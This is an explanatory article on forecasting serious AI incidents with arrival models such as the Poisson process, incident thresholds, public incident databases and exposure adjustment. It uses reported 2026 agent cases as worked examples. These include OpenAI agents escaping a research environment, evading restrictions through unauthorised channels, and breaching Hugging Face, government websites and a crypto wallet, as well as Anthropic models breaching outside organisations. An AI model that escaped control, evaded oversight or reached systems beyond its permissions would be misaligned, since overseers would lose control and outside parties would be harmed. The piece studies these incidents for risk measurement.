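# Forecasting Serious AI Incidents from Their Past Frequency and Timing

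## What an arrival model says about the next incident

An arrival process is a probability model of when events of a given kind occur. A forecaster can fit one to a dated record of past events to estimate the probability of another within a given time. Forecasts of this general kind are well established in epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists them among the open problems for AI.

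An arrival process can be used to estimate how likely another serious AI incident is within three months, whether one has just happened or half a year has passed without one. Instinct is a poor guide to this. After an incident, some people expect several more, while others expect everyone to be more careful. After a long quiet period, some feel safe and others feel that an incident is overdue. Each reaction assumes something about how past incidents relate to future ones. An arrival process states such an assumption mathematically, so that people can calculate with it and check whether it is wrong.

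The data for such a forecast is recent. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, keeps a ledger of cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with some independence) took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. It lists 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* That is about four a month. Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject. Companies took a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to disclose a case, so the data for the latest months is probably incomplete.

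### Events, rates, gaps and hazards

Before calculating anything, the forecaster has to decide what counts as an event. A serious incident is an event involving an AI system that meets a severity threshold stated in advance, such as a death or the loss of an outside organisation's data. Even with a threshold, people can count the same events differently. According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, OpenAI told more than a hundred organisations about incidents involving unauthorised activity by its AI agents, and expected its review of the data to take months. One person might record this as a single incident and another as a hundred, and the two records would give very different forecasts. Sidhu and colleagues also list how to count incidents as an unsettled problem.

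The base rate is how often events of the chosen kind have occurred per unit of time or use. The unit matters because of exposure, the amount of use in which incidents can occur, such as miles driven or hours of agent activity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count from a public database mixes the true frequency of harm per unit of exposure with the scale of deployment and how likely people are to notice and report harm. If incidents double in a year, the reason may be that each hour of use became twice as dangerous or that there were twice as many hours of use.

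The gap is the time between one event and the next. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that the next event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The condition at the end is what separates a hazard from a rate. A glossary from Idaho National Laboratory gives the hazard h(t) as

h(t)Δt ≈ Pr(t < T ≤ t + Δt | T > t)

where T is the time to the event and Δt a short interval. The glossary's definition of an event's frequency is the plain chance of an event between t and t + Δt, with no condition attached. An example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes*, a textbook chapter, makes the difference visible. A bus that comes regularly every 16 minutes has an average rate of one per 16 minutes all day long. For a passenger who has just missed one, the hazard is zero for nearly the whole wait and then shoots up at the end.

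### The constant-rate Poisson process

The simplest arrival process has a constant hazard and follows from three assumptions. First, the numbers of events in non-overlapping periods are independent. Second, the distribution of the number of events in a period depends only on the period's length. Third, events come one at a time, meaning that in a very short interval of length δ, the chance of one event is about λδ, where λ (lambda) is the rate, and the chance of two or more is negligible by comparison.

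To get from there to a forecast, cut a period of length h into m equal slots, with m large. Each slot holds an event with probability about λh/m, independently of the others, so the chance that every slot is empty is (1 − λh/m)^m. As the slots shrink, this approaches exp(−λh). The chance of exactly n events is the binomial probability of n filled slots among m, which in the same limit becomes the Poisson distribution:

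P(n events in time h) = (λh)^n × exp(−λh) / n!

The mean of this distribution is λh. Usually the forecaster wants the chance of at least one event, which is one minus the chance of none:

P(at least one event in time h) = 1 − exp(−λh)

The same expression gives the distribution of the gaps between events. The first gap is longer than t exactly when no event has occurred by time t, so P(gap > t) = exp(−λt). This is the exponential distribution, with mean 1/λ. *Exponential*, an entry in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, notes that it is the only distribution with a constant hazard.

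Suppose now that the severity threshold is an AI agent destroying data or halting a service at an organisation other than its operator, and that this happens four times a year. The figure is illustrative but plausible, since the rate would be 3.9 a year if one case in twelve on Manifold's ledger met that threshold. If events follow a Poisson process with rate λ, and each independently meets a stricter threshold with the same probability p, the events that meet it also form a Poisson process, with rate pλ.

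Over three months λh is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the probability of at least one such incident is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. Four incidents a year average one a quarter, but under the model 37% of quarters have none, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more. Gaps average three months, and half are shorter than about nine weeks. The three-month probability rises more slowly than the rate, from 22% at one incident a year to 39% at two and 86% at eight. At the full rate of the ledger, which has a much lower threshold, the expected number of events in three months is about twelve, and the chance of none is below one in 100,000. Forecasts are therefore worth making only for thresholds that few events meet.

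The hundred notified organisations are a problem for the assumption that events come one at a time. The MIT chapter gives the example of arrivals that always come in pairs. This process satisfies the other two assumptions but is not Poisson unless we count each pair as a single incident. For AI incidents, this suggests grouping events with a common cause before fitting a model.

### After a quiet half-year

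At four incidents a year, the chance of a gap longer than six months is exp(−2), about 14%, so such a gap is unusual but not remarkable. The chance of a gap longer than nine months is exp(−3), about 5%. If six months have already passed without an incident, the chance that the gap lasts another three is exp(−3) / exp(−2) = exp(−1), or 37%. The chance of an incident within those three months is therefore 63%, the same as in the three months right after an incident.

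Statisticians call this property memorylessness and write it as P(X > t + x | X > t) = P(X > x), where X is the gap between incidents. Under a constant rate, a quiet spell makes an incident soon afterwards neither more nor less likely. Only exponential gaps have this property. A passenger who has waited 15 minutes for the punctual bus has at most a minute to go, but if the bus often breaks down, the same 15 minutes suggest that the remaining wait will be very long.

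This reasoning assumes that the rate λ is known. A forecaster who has to estimate λ should lower her forecast after six months without an incident, even if the process is memoryless, because the lack of incidents is evidence that λ is lower than she thought.

Real incident records contain many months with no incidents. Abraham and colleagues collected 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles over 128 months, or 0.59 a month. A Poisson process with that constant rate would leave 56% of months empty, and 57% were empty in the record. This match is weaker evidence for a constant rate than it looks, because the share of empty months would be the same if they all came in a row. Abraham and colleagues see cycles of crisis and recovery in the series. Incidents were also reported after an average delay of 170 days, so some may still be reported for months that now look empty.

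### Why the rate might be constant, and why it might not

Besides being simple, the constant-rate model suits events that come from many independent sources, each of which produces them rarely. The combined stream is then approximately Poisson even if the separate streams are not. Two events close together in time will mostly come from different sources, so the first carries little information about the second. Many companies running AI systems, each with a serious incident only once in many years, would fit this description. They fit it less well when they all run the same model, because one fault can then cause incidents at many companies within days.

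The assumption can fail because the rate changes over calendar time or with use. If agents work twice as many hours this year as last, incidents should become more frequent even if each hour is as dangerous as before. NIST describes a simple approximation for such cases, which treats the rate as constant within each week or month but lets it change from one to the next.

It can also fail because the hazard depends on the time since the last event. Operators might tighten their controls after an incident and relax them over time, in which case the hazard would start low and climb.

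Or events may trigger further events, as when attackers copy a method that has just worked. *Beach-level 24-hour forecasts of Florida red tide-induced respiratory irritation* (Ross, Fish and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from red tides. At the beaches it modelled, the background rate of days with high irritation averaged about 0.005 per day, and one such day added about 0.19 to the rate. By the same formula, 1 − exp(−λh), the chance of high irritation the next day rises from about 0.5% to about 18% after one such day.

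Research on cyberattacks has used several of these models. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) describes how the early work it cites treated attacks as Poisson arrivals with constant or changing rates, and how later work adopted self-exciting models, in which each event temporarily raises the rate, to capture contagion and clustering. The more complex model does not always forecast better. Alerts from intrusion-detection software come in bursts after coordinated campaigns and vulnerability announcements, so their rate is not stable. But in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), self-exciting models failed to generalise across severity levels and time scales, and the researchers stopped using them to predict extreme arrivals.

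### Base rates and the reference-class objection

The base rate is the place to start, whichever model a forecaster uses. A count of past incidents includes every route that has led to a recorded incident, whereas a forecast that starts from a story about a particular system, flaw and victim covers only one. Starting from the base rate also lets others dispute later adjustments, such as a claim that new safeguards have halved the risk. That claim would lower the rate from four incidents a year to two, and the chance of at least one incident in three months from 63% to 39%.

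Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, deny that this procedure can work for human extinction caused by AI. An estimate from past observations needs a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the new one. A car insurer might use drivers in the same city, narrowed by age and type of car. The estimate is more accurate when the process behind the past cases closely resembles the process behind the new one. Estimates are reliable for coin tosses, while for car accidents, they suggest, the estimate might shift by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Estimates for geopolitical events are less reliable, and those for extinction by AI are less reliable still. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for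 it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, none of these bears on whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. Nobody has directly observed a catastrophic asteroid impact either, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts using a model that connects size with frequency, whereas they have no comparable theory for AI.

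Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, is more hopeful about forecasting events that look unique. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could group it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI is far more singular than that. They add that we cannot use track records to decide whom to believe. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability and reports it, while another also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard measure of accuracy, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart.

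The objection has much less force against events that have already recurred. Narayanan and Kapoor call the missing reference class "a matter of degree, not kind", and they accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, partly because these are not unique or rare. Vehicle collisions and intrusions by agents are much closer to the insurer's problem than to extinction. Forecasts about them can also be checked quickly. A forecaster who gives a 63% chance of an incident every quarter expects incidents in seven or eight of the next twelve quarters. If the true chance is 30%, incidents will typically occur in only three or four, so three years of results are enough to raise serious doubts about her model. Accurate forecasts of these incidents would not justify a probability for catastrophes, which needs a separate argument about how frequency falls as severity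 rises.

Even for recurrent events, it is hard to find enough similar past cases because AI systems change. If a forecaster counts only the past year's incidents, they closely match current AI, but there are very few of them. Going back ten years adds more incidents, many of them from systems that nobody runs any more.

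## Defining a serious incident and dating the record

The number of past cases a forecaster can use depends on her severity threshold. Governments and international bodies have written several thresholds, and the same event can be serious under one and not under another. One example is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026, hundreds of the company's agents escaped a controlled research environment that July and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. Nobody has reported an injury, but OpenAI has acknowledged the incident and called it a "warning shot", as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports.

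### Six thresholds and one attack

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, separates AI incidents from hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD also has a stricter category of serious incident, and lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have set their own thresholds.

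| Threshold | What has to happen | Does the Hugging Face attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to the harms of an OECD incident | Only if it did no actual harm |
| OECD incident | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Probably |
| OECD serious incident | Death, or a serious form of the harms above | Probably not |
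| EU AI Act, serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Probably not |
| California's SB 53, critical safety incident | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Open to dispute |
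| New York's RAISE Act, safety incident (2025 text) | Critical harm, or an event such as a model acting without a user's request, if it is evidence of a greater risk of critical harm | Probably |

The OECD and EU definitions of a serious incident look almost identical but differ on rights. The OECD requires a serious violation, while the EU AI Act counts any infringement of obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. A hiring system that unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity could therefore be a serious incident under EU law but an ordinary incident under the OECD definition.

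The California and New York laws cover much larger harms. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's definition of critical harm requires at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the New York act closer to California's wording, so a forecaster has to name both the law and the version.

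Whether the attack meets California's threshold depends on the clause about deception. Arab48's *خرجوا من البيئة العازلة* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted the models used unauthorised communication channels and got past the restrictions on them. Readers may disagree about whether this deceived the developer or merely evaded its controls. The behaviour would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and to have happened in a test that was not designed to bring it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already uses the term "critical safety incident", in a section on identifying such incidents and reporting them externally.

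For forecasts over a few months, a threshold between the strictest ones and the OECD's incident category is more useful than either. The strictest thresholds leave too few events to estimate a rate, while the OECD's category includes thousands of events that have little in common. One candidate, called here the unauthorised-access threshold, counts cases where an AI agent run by a developer or tester gets into an outside party's non-public system, or uses that party's property, without permission. The Hugging Face attack meets this threshold, and applying it does not require judging how close the world came to catastrophe.

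### How four public records count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes reports from the public and from experts, and its editors group reports about the same event under one numbered entry. On 21 September 2026, the highest entry number on its front page was 1697. The database added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July.

The last figure is 36% higher than the one before, but Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating such increases as changes in how often harm occurs. Manipulated media around Kosovo's election prompted him to go back through earlier local coverage, and at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Without those 15, the increase would be 22%. Only 11 of the 148 are in his group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and he left several agent cases from late July for the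 next roundup.

A new entry may also describe an old event. Of the first 122 entries in that batch, 41 have an incident date in May, June or July 2026, and the oldest is dated 1 January 2020. Some of the dates are probably placeholders, because 14 of the 122 fall on the first of a month, when about four would by chance, and three unrelated events share the date 1 May 2025. Placeholder dates hardly affect yearly counts, but they distort a model of the gaps between events, because the model will treat events with the same date as having really happened on the same day.

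The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is almost entirely automated and showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 12 November 2026, eleven times the AIID's highest number. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model then discards groups that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Next, the models classify each article separately, and the event receives the majority label. Finally, software compares the summary of each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether to merge them. The OECD's methodology page gives the output as around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another.

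Much of that total would not help anyone forecast serious incidents. The entries for 9 and 10 November list as hazards a prediction that AI will cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Norway's restrictions on new data centres. Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered, is listed as an incident. The dates are also a problem. The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June, but the monitor has an entry for it dated 10 November, when the prime minister's plan for an AI regulator was in the news. That entry's explanation describes the breach as "potentially a breach of legal obligations", which sounds closer to the OECD's definition of a hazard than to the label it received.

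MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language-model pipeline to read the AIID's reports and score the harm in each incident on a severity scale with 13 categories. It collects no events of its own, so its total is the AIID's total, and agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm either. The tracker is useful because it lets forecasters set a minimum severity and see which incidents remain. MIT says the pipeline agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with expert reviewers. Even a few wrong scores can considerably change the count for a rare category such as severe harm, so those cases are worth reading by hand.

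The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searches publicly available material for cases in which AI systems acted against their users' intentions. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that such evidence is needed because tests can produce behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use. The Observatory had recorded 1,664 incidents by August 2026, including 306 in July, according to a blog post, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The July figure was 94% above June's, which implies about 158 incidents in June. Most of these records provide little information about serious incidents, since an agent can act against its user's wishes without harming anybody.

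### The agent cases of 2026

None of these records lists separately the cases in which agents run by developers or testers reached real systems outside their own organisation. For 2026, many of the dates come from the companies' disclosures. OpenAI set up a public page of cases after the July attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page listed 19 cases by 16 October, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. Most had happened in May or June.

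OpenAI described more cases in two other posts, one in July about a model that works on tasks for long periods and one in August about what its models did during tests by outside evaluators. Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, reports on other services that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack accessed. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 is the best source for the attack's dates. Anadolu Agency covered Anthropic's disclosure of breaches by its own models in July, and the Press Trust of India covered a case at OpenAI in September.

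A dash in the table marks a missing date.

| What the agents reached | Whose agents | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outside organisations | Anthropic's, during security tests | From April | – | 30 July | Anadolu Agency |
| An Australian health department website | OpenAI's | June | – | By 10 November | OECD |
| A government website with hospital-bed data | OpenAI's | June | August or September | By 16 October | Forlini |
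| An organisation's internal systems | OpenAI's | June | August or September | By 16 October | Forlini |
| Someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | OpenAI's | 26 June | September | By 16 October | Forlini |
| A public GitHub repository | OpenAI's | – | – | July | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face and four other services | OpenAI's | 11–13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | 16 July, by Hugging Face; the other four by 30 July | OpenAI's technical report; Abdullahi |
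| The public internet, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the company Irregular | OpenAI's | – | – | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission | OpenAI's | Summer | – | By 25 September | Arab48 |
| Image-hosting sites, with 53 images from ChatGPT users | OpenAI's | – | – | 25 September | Arab48 |
| An outside chatbot | OpenAI's, during training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Press Trust of India |

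KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its systems hacked into places they should not have, but without a date the case cannot be included in a model of when incidents occur. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. OpenAI's prominence in the table may partly reflect how much it has disclosed and how closely others have looked at it.

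Arrival models need the date of occurrence, which is often the last to become known. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. In the wallet case, a model made a payment in June that OpenAI discovered in September and disclosed in October. A forecaster who compiled this table at the end of September would have missed at least three of the four June cases. If she now dated those three by disclosure, they would all fall in the same week of October, and she might wrongly conclude that incidents come in bursts because OpenAI published several reports together.

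The table may also list the same event twice. The Australian breach and the hospital-bed case both took place in June and involved an OpenAI agent and a government website with health information. OpenAI did not name the government in the second case. Until someone does, a forecaster should keep two counts, one that treats the cases as a single event and one that treats them as separate events.

### One campaign or seven hundred agents

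The Hugging Face attack can be counted as one event, five or about 700. It was one campaign that reached five services, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in August that about 700 agents had taken part. The OECD's definition covers both an event and a "series of events", so it does not settle which count to use. Anthropic's July disclosure raises a similar problem, because misconfigured tests led to breaches at three organisations and code from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

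News reports of the same events can differ by a factor of fifty in how many incidents they count. Arab48 treats the transfer of 53 user images as a single incident. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC, counts at least 53 incidents, one for each transfer.

Six rows of the table meet the unauthorised-access threshold: Anthropic's three organisations, the two health websites, the internal systems, the wallet and the Hugging Face attack. The US government websites do not, because OpenAI says its agents obtained only public information there. Counting one event per row gives six events, or five if the health websites are the same case. Counting one per victim gives eleven or twelve. If all of them fall within the six months from April to September and the rate is constant, five events would leave 43% of months without an incident, and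 twelve would leave 14%.

The lower count suits the constant-rate Poisson process better, because five services compromised by the same group of agents over a weekend are not separate arrivals. By the same reasoning, the 700 agents would count as one event. This reasoning is harder to apply to Anthropic's cases, which date back to April. If the same faulty set-up allowed all three breaches, they share a cause. But if weeks passed between them, each was also a new chance for someone to notice the fault, and an organisation assessing its own risk would care that the fault did harm three times.

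Merging every incident that closely followed another also removes the evidence that would support a self-exciting model.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by keeping a detailed list and deriving the merged one from it. Each breach of an outside party gets its own line, with a label for the campaign or faulty set-up behind it. The numbers of agents and systems involved go in separate columns because they measure an event's size. For the main count, the forecaster merges breaches that share a label and occurred before anyone had a realistic chance to correct the fault. She dates the merged event by the first unauthorised action. If she knows only the month, she records only the month.

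New information about a known event changes its existing lines or adds lines under the same label. The four further services that became known in late July therefore belong to the Hugging Face campaign. Similar behaviour at different companies is not enough to merge incidents. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, discusses the Hugging Face, Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute cases together and places them all at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale, but describes them as separate incidents. They had different operators and test environments, and fixing one would not have prevented the others.

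The forecaster should calculate the forecast twice, counting Anthropic's three breaches first as one event and then as three. If both forecasts lead to the same decision, she doesn't need to settle which count is right.

### Tens of thousands of cases under review

A list of five or six events looks very short compared with what the companies are still examining. Common Dreams reported in late September that they were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, some involving government sites (*AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*, 2026). According to Mint, OpenAI alone is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data.

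The published totals for OpenAI vary widely. According to Arab48, press reports counted about 24 incidents of unwanted agent behaviour by mid-September, but the company's page listed 19 a month later. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that, according to the state, this is more than the company had made public or outside researchers had found. These figures need not contradict each other, because losing control of an agent during a test is different from reaching an outside system, and a company may know of cases it has not yet written up.

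A case under review may not be an incident. According to Gândul, OpenAI told the BBC that some organisations might decide from what it sent them that the information was public anyway or that the contact did not worry them, while others might find a security flaw. Several organisations asked OpenAI not to name them, so some cases that meet the threshold may never appear in public under the victim's name.

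Even a tiny share of the cases under review could swamp the list. If there are 20,000 of them and one in a thousand meets the unauthorised-access threshold, the review will add 20 events, several times the present total. If one in ten thousand does, it will add two. Nobody outside the companies can currently say which is closer, so the five or six known events are a minimum. Any additions would mostly belong to months that have already passed, and would raise the estimated past rate without meaning that incidents had become more frequent. (Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* carries a similar warning about the AIID's counts for earlier years.)

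The backlog also means that "another incident will occur by March" and "another incident will come to light by March" can have very different probabilities. The second could come true through the disclosure of an incident from June 2026, even if no new incident occurs. To be checkable, a forecast should give the threshold for a serious incident, say whether the incident has to occur or only become public within the period, and set a later date for settling the question, so that companies have time to discover and disclose what happened.

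## Separating more incidents from more use and more reporting

A raw incident count mixes the amount of use, the danger per unit of use and the reporting of incidents. As a formula:

recorded incidents per year = exposure per year × incidents per unit of exposure × probability that an incident enters the record

Suppose that AI agents worked one million hours last year and three million this year, and that a database recorded 6 cases above the unauthorised-access threshold last year and 12 this year. If the database captured 20% of cases last year and better reporting raised that share to 30% this year, there were 30 actual cases last year and 40 this year. Recorded cases doubled, but actual cases rose by only a third, and actual cases per million hours fell from 30 to about 13.

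Other histories could have produced the same record. If reporting had stayed at 20%, the actual number of incidents would have doubled to 60, and incidents per million hours would have fallen only to 20. If reporting had dropped to about 13%, there would have been 90 incidents, and the rate per hour would not have changed. The recorded count is the product of hours of use, incidents per hour, and the share of incidents reported, so a forecaster needs outside information about two of these to work out the third.

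*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes reporting as a chain of steps in which someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it on. A database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 80% of events got through each of these six steps, 26% would reach the database. Raising the rate to 90% at each step would increase that to 53%, so recorded incidents would about double with no change in use or danger.

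Increased reporting probably accounts for some of the growth in recorded incidents. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that greater media scrutiny of AI explains part of the rise.

### Vehicles, where companies count the miles

Self-driving vehicles are a real case close to the invented example above, and the data on them is unusually good. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved property damage rather than injuries. They estimate that autonomous vehicles drove about 57 million miles in the US in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes rose 1.9-fold while miles rose 3.3-fold,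 so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. Reporting was mandatory in both years, so it probably changed less than it does in a database of news stories.

The mileage in this calculation is less reliable than the crash count. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues had to extrapolate it from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its market share, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would put the 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, which would still be a decline.

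A forecaster at the end of 2024 would have done badly by assuming that either the number of crashes or the rate per mile would stay the same in 2025. A constant number gives 537 crashes for 2025, and a constant rate gives about 1,760, even when calculated with the exact 2025 mileage.

For most kinds of AI there are no mandatory reports, only databases of news stories. Abraham and colleagues tested how much such a database reveals by comparing AIID's vehicle incidents with the collisions that companies testing autonomous vehicles must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. The comparison covers 85 months by their count, although the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. AIID has at most four incidents in any month, while the DMV has up to 22 collisions.

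The correlation between the two monthly series is 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late news coverage, raises the correlation to at most 0.199, which is not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months of each series into six phases, which run from no recorded incidents through rapid expansion to rare incidents under effective control. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The low agreement is partly due to sparse data. AIID recorded no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the DMV recorded at least one collision every month, so the phases could not match in those 46. In the other 39 months, they matched 13 times.

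Sparse data is a less convincing explanation for what happened after Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended operations in October 2023. Its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. AIID's vehicle incidents rose slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a burst of media coverage.

The database also includes events that are not collisions. Of the three vehicle incidents with the highest severity rating in the study, one concerns the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Two fatal crashes, involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test vehicle in 2018, have lower ratings. A forecaster who used these ratings to set a severity threshold could exclude both crashes.

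Dividing by miles gives a more hopeful but uncertain picture. From December 2020 to November 2024, AIID recorded 39 vehicle incidents and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years, which would be a large improvement if it were real. But the p-value is 0.274, which means that if the rate had no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues read the result as a sign that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, accounts for the incidents. The data fits that reading but is too limited to rule out a constant or even a rising rate per mile. The calculation also divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

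Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should decide which phase a type of incident is in, using the statistics as one input. To show how this could work, they read AIID's vehicle reports without the DMV data, leaving out Teslas because a human was supervising them. The three turning points they identified in California were Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and Cruise's exit after an accident in October 2023. These are changes in deployment, so they reflect how much the cars were driven more than how dangerous they were per mile. The test was also easy because the researchers already knew the industry's history.

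### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues needed a proxy for use. They took eight leading deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and counted their stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. A star loses half its weight every 24 months. The resulting index stands in for exposure in a model of 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025:

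log(μ) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × media + log(exposure)

Here μ is the expected number of incidents in a month, t is time, and media is Google search interest in the word "deepfake". The exposure term has a fixed coefficient of one, so if the index doubles, expected incidents double. The other terms describe incidents per unit of the index.

Actual counts vary around μ according to a negative binomial distribution, whose variance can exceed its mean, whereas a Poisson distribution's variance must equal its mean. The deepfake counts were overdispersed, varying 1.85 times as much as the Poisson version of the model allowed.

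The model includes a media term to separate harm from attention. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches is associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate is very uncertain (p = 0.121). The approximate 95% interval runs from 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many. Incidents also increase searches, as happened when a deepfake of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, so adjusting for attention may remove some of the harm the model is supposed to measure.

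GitHub stars are a far weaker measure of use than miles. They can miss people who make deepfakes with a commercial app, and they count developers who may never make a deepfake. Abraham and colleagues also scaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so it can grow at most tenfold. If real use grew a hundredfold, the rest of the growth would appear in the model as something else, such as greater danger per use.

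After these adjustments, they find that deepfake risk moved to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before raw counts surged, and stayed there. The finding held when they changed the half-life of the stars and several other settings, but every version relied on the same eight projects. The shift also appeared under both a higher and a lower dispersion setting. They chose the higher one, although it fits the counts less well, because the lower one left too little variation for their software to search for breaks.

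The adjusted risk depends heavily on the proxy for use. From February to September 2025, AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate of any period in the series, but the adjusted risk was near its historical average because the star index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or the index had simply grown faster than the incidents. A forecast of next month's incident count would still start from about 13.

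### An index for frontier AI

Use is even harder to measure for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because people use these models for many purposes. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined several partial measures. The report argues for a large market in AI insurance, and its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such a market.

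Their incident index averages AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures of actions such as removing content and banning accounts. Their usage index averages user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, tokens (the units of text that models process), and business spending on access to models, which counts twice. With 2023 set to 1, the incident index was 3.77 in 2025 and the usage index was 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

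The fall in the ratio does not depend on any one source. When Trout and colleagues left out each series in turn, the ratio for 2025 was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. When they left out two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception used only the companies' disclosures, which barely cover 2023.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that media attention inflates AIID's counts, while journalists lose interest in familiar failures, and they suspect that this under-reporting is the larger effect. They also note that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that these companies' figures include harm they prevented. The number of lawsuits depends on the legal market as well as on harm. Token counts are an imperfect measure of use because newer models that reason at length use many more tokens for little extra benefit, and Google's figures include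 AI in its search engine. The comparison also has only three annual data points.

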